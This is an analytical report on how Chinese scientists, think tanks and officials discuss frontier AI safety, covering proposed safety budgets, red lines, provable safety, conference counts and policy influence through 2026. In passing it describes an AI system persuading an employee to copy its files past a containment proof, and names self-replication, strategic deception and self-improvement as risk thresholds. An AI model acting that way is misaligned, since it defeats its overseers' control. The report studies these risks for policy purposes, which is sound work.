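A share of staff and a share of the budget are very different measures. Suppose a company spends 1 billion yuan a year on AI research, with 300 million going to salaries and 700 million to computing. One-third of the budget is about 333 million. If a fifth of the staff work on safety and earn average salaries, they cost 60 million, or 6 per cent of the budget, plus whatever computing they are allowed to use. That computing could add a lot to the total. Concordia AI reported that Zhou Bowen, who later became director of Shanghai AI Lab, predicted at a forum in December 2023 that aligning a model would eventually take more computing power than training it.

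The purposes also differ, since "ethics" at Ant Group could include privacy or offensive content, which have little to do with losing control of AI. Concordia could not verify the company's figure but found some indirect support for it. Ant employees were the only lead authors of an international standard for testing the security of language models, which shows that Ant has people working on security but gives little indication of how many.

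Both Zhangs signed statements asking for one-third but asked for much less on their own, perhaps because they thought companies would accept a lower figure more easily. Neither the Ditchley nor the Beijing statement explains why the share should be one-third rather than a quarter or a half. Zhang Hongjiang compared AI with nuclear power, saying that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their R&D costs on safety. But a nuclear plant's basic job is well understood, so safety is the main thing left to research, whereas AI companies are still trying to make their product more capable.

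Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, endorsed the one-third figure at WAIC in July 2024. The Venice statement instead proposes international funds for independent research, worth a "significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending. The CASS draft law offers tax credits to companies that do safety work.

### Proof and proportion

The 2025 edition's period includes WAIC 2024, the Venice meeting and the third version of the CASS draft law, from March 2025. The draft keeps licences for high-risk uses and adds protection for whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. That protection could help enforce any red line, because a company's own engineers will often be the first to know that a model has crossed it.

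At WAIC, Andrew Yao proposed pursuing "provably safe AGI", according to Concordia AI's January 2025 review. To prove a system safe, researchers generally describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, state exactly what the system must never do, and then prove that it cannot do so if the description is accurate. This method already works for some software. For example, an engineer can prove that a program never writes to files outside its own folder.

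Mathematical proof is much harder to apply to the Beijing red lines, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "unduly" increasing one's power. A proof is also only as reliable as the description it starts from, and an AI system that cannot copy its own files might still persuade an employee to copy them. The Venice statement has a partial remedy, which is to keep checking that the assumptions behind a safety case still hold and to shut the model down safely if it is operating outside them. In one of the projects it announced in July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab is starting by trying to verify the code that AI agents write, which is far easier than verifying the agents themselves.

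Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, would rely more on a system's own values. The Spring 2024 edition describes a speech to political advisers in which he called for giving AGI a value system and a cognitive structure, a "heart" in the machine, to align it with human norms. If this worked, it would cover situations that no list of prohibitions anticipates. But someone would still have to use tests and proofs to check that the values were the right ones.

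At the same conference, Zhou Bowen proposed a "45-degree law" for the pace of AI development. He argued that, on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, development should follow the diagonal. His colleague Wang Yingchun described this as a ratio of roughly 1:1, according to Concordia AI (2024). The proposal rightly implies that safety work should not wait until a model is finished, but it has a serious problem as a rule because capability and safety have no common unit. A laboratory could choose its scales so that almost any record of progress came out at 45 degrees. If the ratio applied to spending, half the budget would go to safety, more than even the IDAIS scientists asked for.

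Zhou also suggested setting red lines, with yellow lines as warnings, and this part is easier to put into practice. In July 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with both kinds of threshold for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. According to Concordia AI, a companion report tested 18 large models against them. With thresholds like these, testers don't need to compare safety with capability. They only have to establish whether a model has reached a certain level of danger, although they still have to choose that level.

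## Who speaks, where, and how much weight the statements carry

Thresholds and red lines have no force until a government or company adopts them, so the experts' audience matters. In 2023 the experts mostly talked to other scientists. According to the executive summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, they discussed frontier risks in depth that year at BAAI's conference and at the Zhongguancun Forum, a science and technology gathering in Beijing.

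### From conferences to party newspapers

Some of the warnings reached party officials. The Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* describes two articles that Gao Wen wrote in November and December 2023 for newspapers under the party's Publicity Department and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He mentioned the risk that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned. Gao had also given Xi Jinping and other top leaders a presentation on AI in 2018.

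The same edition records Zhu Songchun's speech to delegates of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the top national political advisory body. Zhu raised the risk of losing control of AI, but he also discussed how to achieve AGI and China's advantages in the competition. Some delegates may well have left thinking mainly that China should build AGI and could get there first.

The January 2025 review added state media, citing the Xinhua and *People's Daily* pieces on AI agents. The *People's Daily* piece was one of three expert essays on a page about AI oversight. Publication in such outlets shows that editors considered the subject acceptable, but it does not amount to party endorsement. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, went further in *People's Tribune*, a journal managed by the *People's Daily*. Concordia AI reports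 that he called for national security agendas to include existential risks from AI, and for a body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers.

CAICT had been writing about frontier risks for longer. It said in a November 2023 paper that a loss of control over large models could have catastrophic results, though it devoted more of the paper to information security and false information. It returned to the subject in its four reports of late 2024. Concordia AI thinks CAICT may publish more research on AI governance than any comparable think tank, so the content of its reports is better evidence of its priorities than their number.

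### Counting conference forums

Concordia AI also counted how many forums at three government-backed conferences were about AI safety and governance.

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 10 of 133 (7.5%) | 15 of 107 (14%) | All forums |
| World Internet Conference | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Forums on AI |
| Zhongguancun Forum | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | Forums on AI |

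The share of WAIC forums on safety nearly doubled, partly because the conference held fewer forums. If the total had stayed at 133, the 15 safety forums would have made up 11.3 per cent. One of the 15 was Concordia AI's own. In 2025 Concordia AI counted 16 safety forums out of more than 100, which it described as roughly the same level as the year before. Safety did become more prominent, because WAIC devoted a plenary session to it for the first time.

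The share of World Internet Conference forums on safety rose from zero to half, but with only four forums, adding or dropping one safety forum would change the share a lot. Concordia counted no safety forums at Zhongguancun in 2023, yet its report that year cited the event for in-depth discussion of frontier risks. Both can be true, since speakers can raise the subject at a forum about something else. The counts measure what organisers put on the programme, and they combine safety with governance, so a forum on ordinary regulation could qualify.

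Experts can also get a place on the programme without leaders paying attention. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign contributors released a report, co-led by Zeng Yi, warning of risks to "even human survival". But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. *AI Safety in China #24* concludes that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving discussion of frontier risk there.

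### What officials have said

Li Qiang, China's premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that AI must not cross certain red lines. In an interview two months later, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for ensuring human control of AI, making systems easier to interpret and predict, and assessing their risks. The Spring 2024 edition records both remarks in its chapter on international governance. Its chapter on domestic governance also mentions Wang's interview, but concludes that the top leaders were promoting development and safety together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

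Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, discussed AI risk in a speech at Davos in January 2025. The January review includes the speech under international governance, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) gives a longer account. Ding compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which drivers need before they can accelerate with confidence. He also warned of a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable danger that people neglect. Chinese officials rarely use the term for specific risks, and when they have used it about finance, the government has tended to act as well. But Ding used it for disorderly competition between countries over AI, not for AI systems escaping control.

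In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. His remarks were more specific than earlier high-level documents, although the official summary did not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a commentary published by DigiChina. At WAIC that July, Li Qiang said humanity should always control AI. A year later, Xi used the words "loss of control" in his WAIC speech, his first known use of them about AI specifically. According to another DigiChina commentary, it is unclear whether he meant what alignment researchers mean by the term.

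### A small but influential group

The expert-views chapter of the Spring 2024 report (May 2024) names eleven people, and the corresponding section of the January 2025 review names four: Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Sun Maosong, a Tsinghua professor who called for better data sets for testing large models. No name appears in both lists, which gives a misleading impression of turnover because Concordia reorganised the section between the two reports. Yao is also in the Spring 2024 report, but in the chapter on international governance, as a convener of IDAIS.

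The same people appear more consistently in the newsletters. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying all spoke in Paris in February 2025, around the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and all three signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July. Zeng and Zhou also appear repeatedly.

Zhou, Ng and Tse called the experts who agreed on red lines with foreign scientists a "small but influential" group. Only 13 Chinese experts signed the Beijing statement. "Influential" refers to the experts' positions, since they include a former vice foreign minister, the heads of major research institutes and people who run AI companies.

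The new association gives some of these experts an institutional base. Its founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and it presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At WAIC in July 2025, an official from China's economic planning agency said the members had set it up "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) treats the launch as important evidence about China's safety debate, but notes that China was also increasingly using AI to drive economic growth.

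### Public statements and private beliefs

These statements could be meant for foreigners. China wants more say over global AI rules and fewer American restrictions on chips, and talking about shared dangers helps with both. This explanation fits officials fairly well. Li and Ding spoke at Davos, and WAIC also has a large foreign audience, whereas the 2025 Government Work Report, which sets out the government's priorities for the year, did not address AI safety. However, the Politburo met in Beijing to discuss Chinese policy, and a revised national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics.

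The argument that the warnings are meant only for foreign audiences works less well for the experts. Gao, Zhu and Lu were addressing Chinese officials and party readers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Huang Tiejun was writing about advanced AI as early as 2015, which was long before the subject had much diplomatic value. Researchers at a national laboratory in Beijing described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, quoting the IDAIS statement from Venice and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They would have had little reason to repeat the warnings in that journal if only foreign audiences mattered.

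Speaking to a domestic audience doesn't guarantee sincerity. A scientist who persuades officials that AI is dangerous may gain research funding or a seat on a committee. Political limits on speech also make both alarm and silence harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the debate's quietness to "control, not consent". AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines Chinese coverage of four Western essays on superintelligence. It finds that the summaries were urgent and credible but often left out sensitive topics, such as rivalry with the United States or party control. Chinese experts may leave similar topics out of their own lists of dangers.

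People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are. According to Concordia AI, Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. The number of research groups that met Concordia's criteria rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. Researchers also have career reasons to publish, but they are at least spending time on the problem.

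The companies' record is weaker. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy worldwide. In 2024 Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement, whose red line on self-improvement requires human assistance. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Such a model would hardly have the required assistance, though Zhang's signature did not bind the company. He may have been sincere in 2024 and later changed his mind, or decided that Zhipu could not hold back while its competitors went ahead.

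### How far the group speaks for others

Concordia AI selected people who were worried, so its reports can't show how common their views are. The growth in safety papers doesn't show this either, because much of the research concerns alignment and robustness, which companies also need to sell a reliable chatbot. Someone who studies how users trick a model into breaking its rules may never think about extinction.

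Chinese experts also disagree about remedies. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led the CASS draft law, argued in late 2025 that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or use of AI that poses extreme risks. He acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars had not agreed whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

In December 2024 the head of an office at the China Institutes for Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. It recommends preventing the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, but also treats developing AI more slowly than other countries as a danger in itself. It does not explicitly discuss humans losing control of AI. A later issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, reports that an expert at a leading national security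 think tank did warn about this, so the concern was not confined to computer scientists.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes other Chinese experts, who regard both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as attempts to contain China. The *Global Times* has as much reason to look for experts with this view as Concordia has to look for experts worried about AI risk, so neither selection is a good guide to what most Chinese experts think.

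Polls have not filled the gap in evidence about expert views. A March 2024 poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper surveyed the public rather than experts. It found that 63 per cent of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but over two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

### From experts to policy

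Experts have clearly influenced the advisory parts of Chinese policy. Sheehan (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, dates the first hint of frontier safety in policy discussion to September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance published a set of ethical norms. One norm was that AI should remain "always under human control". The norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. The frameworks from the standards committee TC260 are more detailed, and Sheehan and Singer describe the second, from September 2025, as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

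The influence is much weaker once rules become binding. The standards that took effect in November 2025 left out the long-term risks mentioned in an earlier version. China Media Project describes sample test questions, partly created by a key body in the drafting process, that check whether a model recognises advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed Chinese AI safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

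In May 2024 the State Council listed a national AI law as "under preparation", but by March 2025 the legislature was promising only to "strengthen legislative research", even though Zhou Hui's group had been publishing drafts since 2023. Companies had more success in 2023, when regulators relaxed their draft rules on generative AI after industry complaints.

Zheng Nanning and Gao Wen have both warned about AI risks and presented to China's leaders, but there is no public evidence that either man gave the leaders such a warning in person. Zheng lectured at the Politburo's study session three months before he warned at WAIC about AI improving itself, and he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before WAIC. Gao's presentation to Xi came five years before his articles about extinction.

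In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). That same weekend China's minister of state security published an essay about six principal risks from AI, including the threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

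This was a setback for anyone who hoped that Chinese experts' warnings would lead Beijing to support a slowdown, but it was not a clear rejection of the experts' proposals. The IDAIS scientists had asked for red lines, audits and emergency plans rather than a general slowdown, and had not tied these to restrictions on China. An analyst at the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety means if Washington also limits China's access to computing power.

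The American government didn't want to slow down either. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an article for the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, Lee (2026) notes that Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. When Trump and Xi met later that month, they set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel is a small step towards the emergency preparedness that the Venice statement called for.

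Beijing may also resist a slowdown because it trusts its power to intervene. The Straits Times suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. That might work against a system running in a Chinese data centre, but not against copies running abroad.

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.
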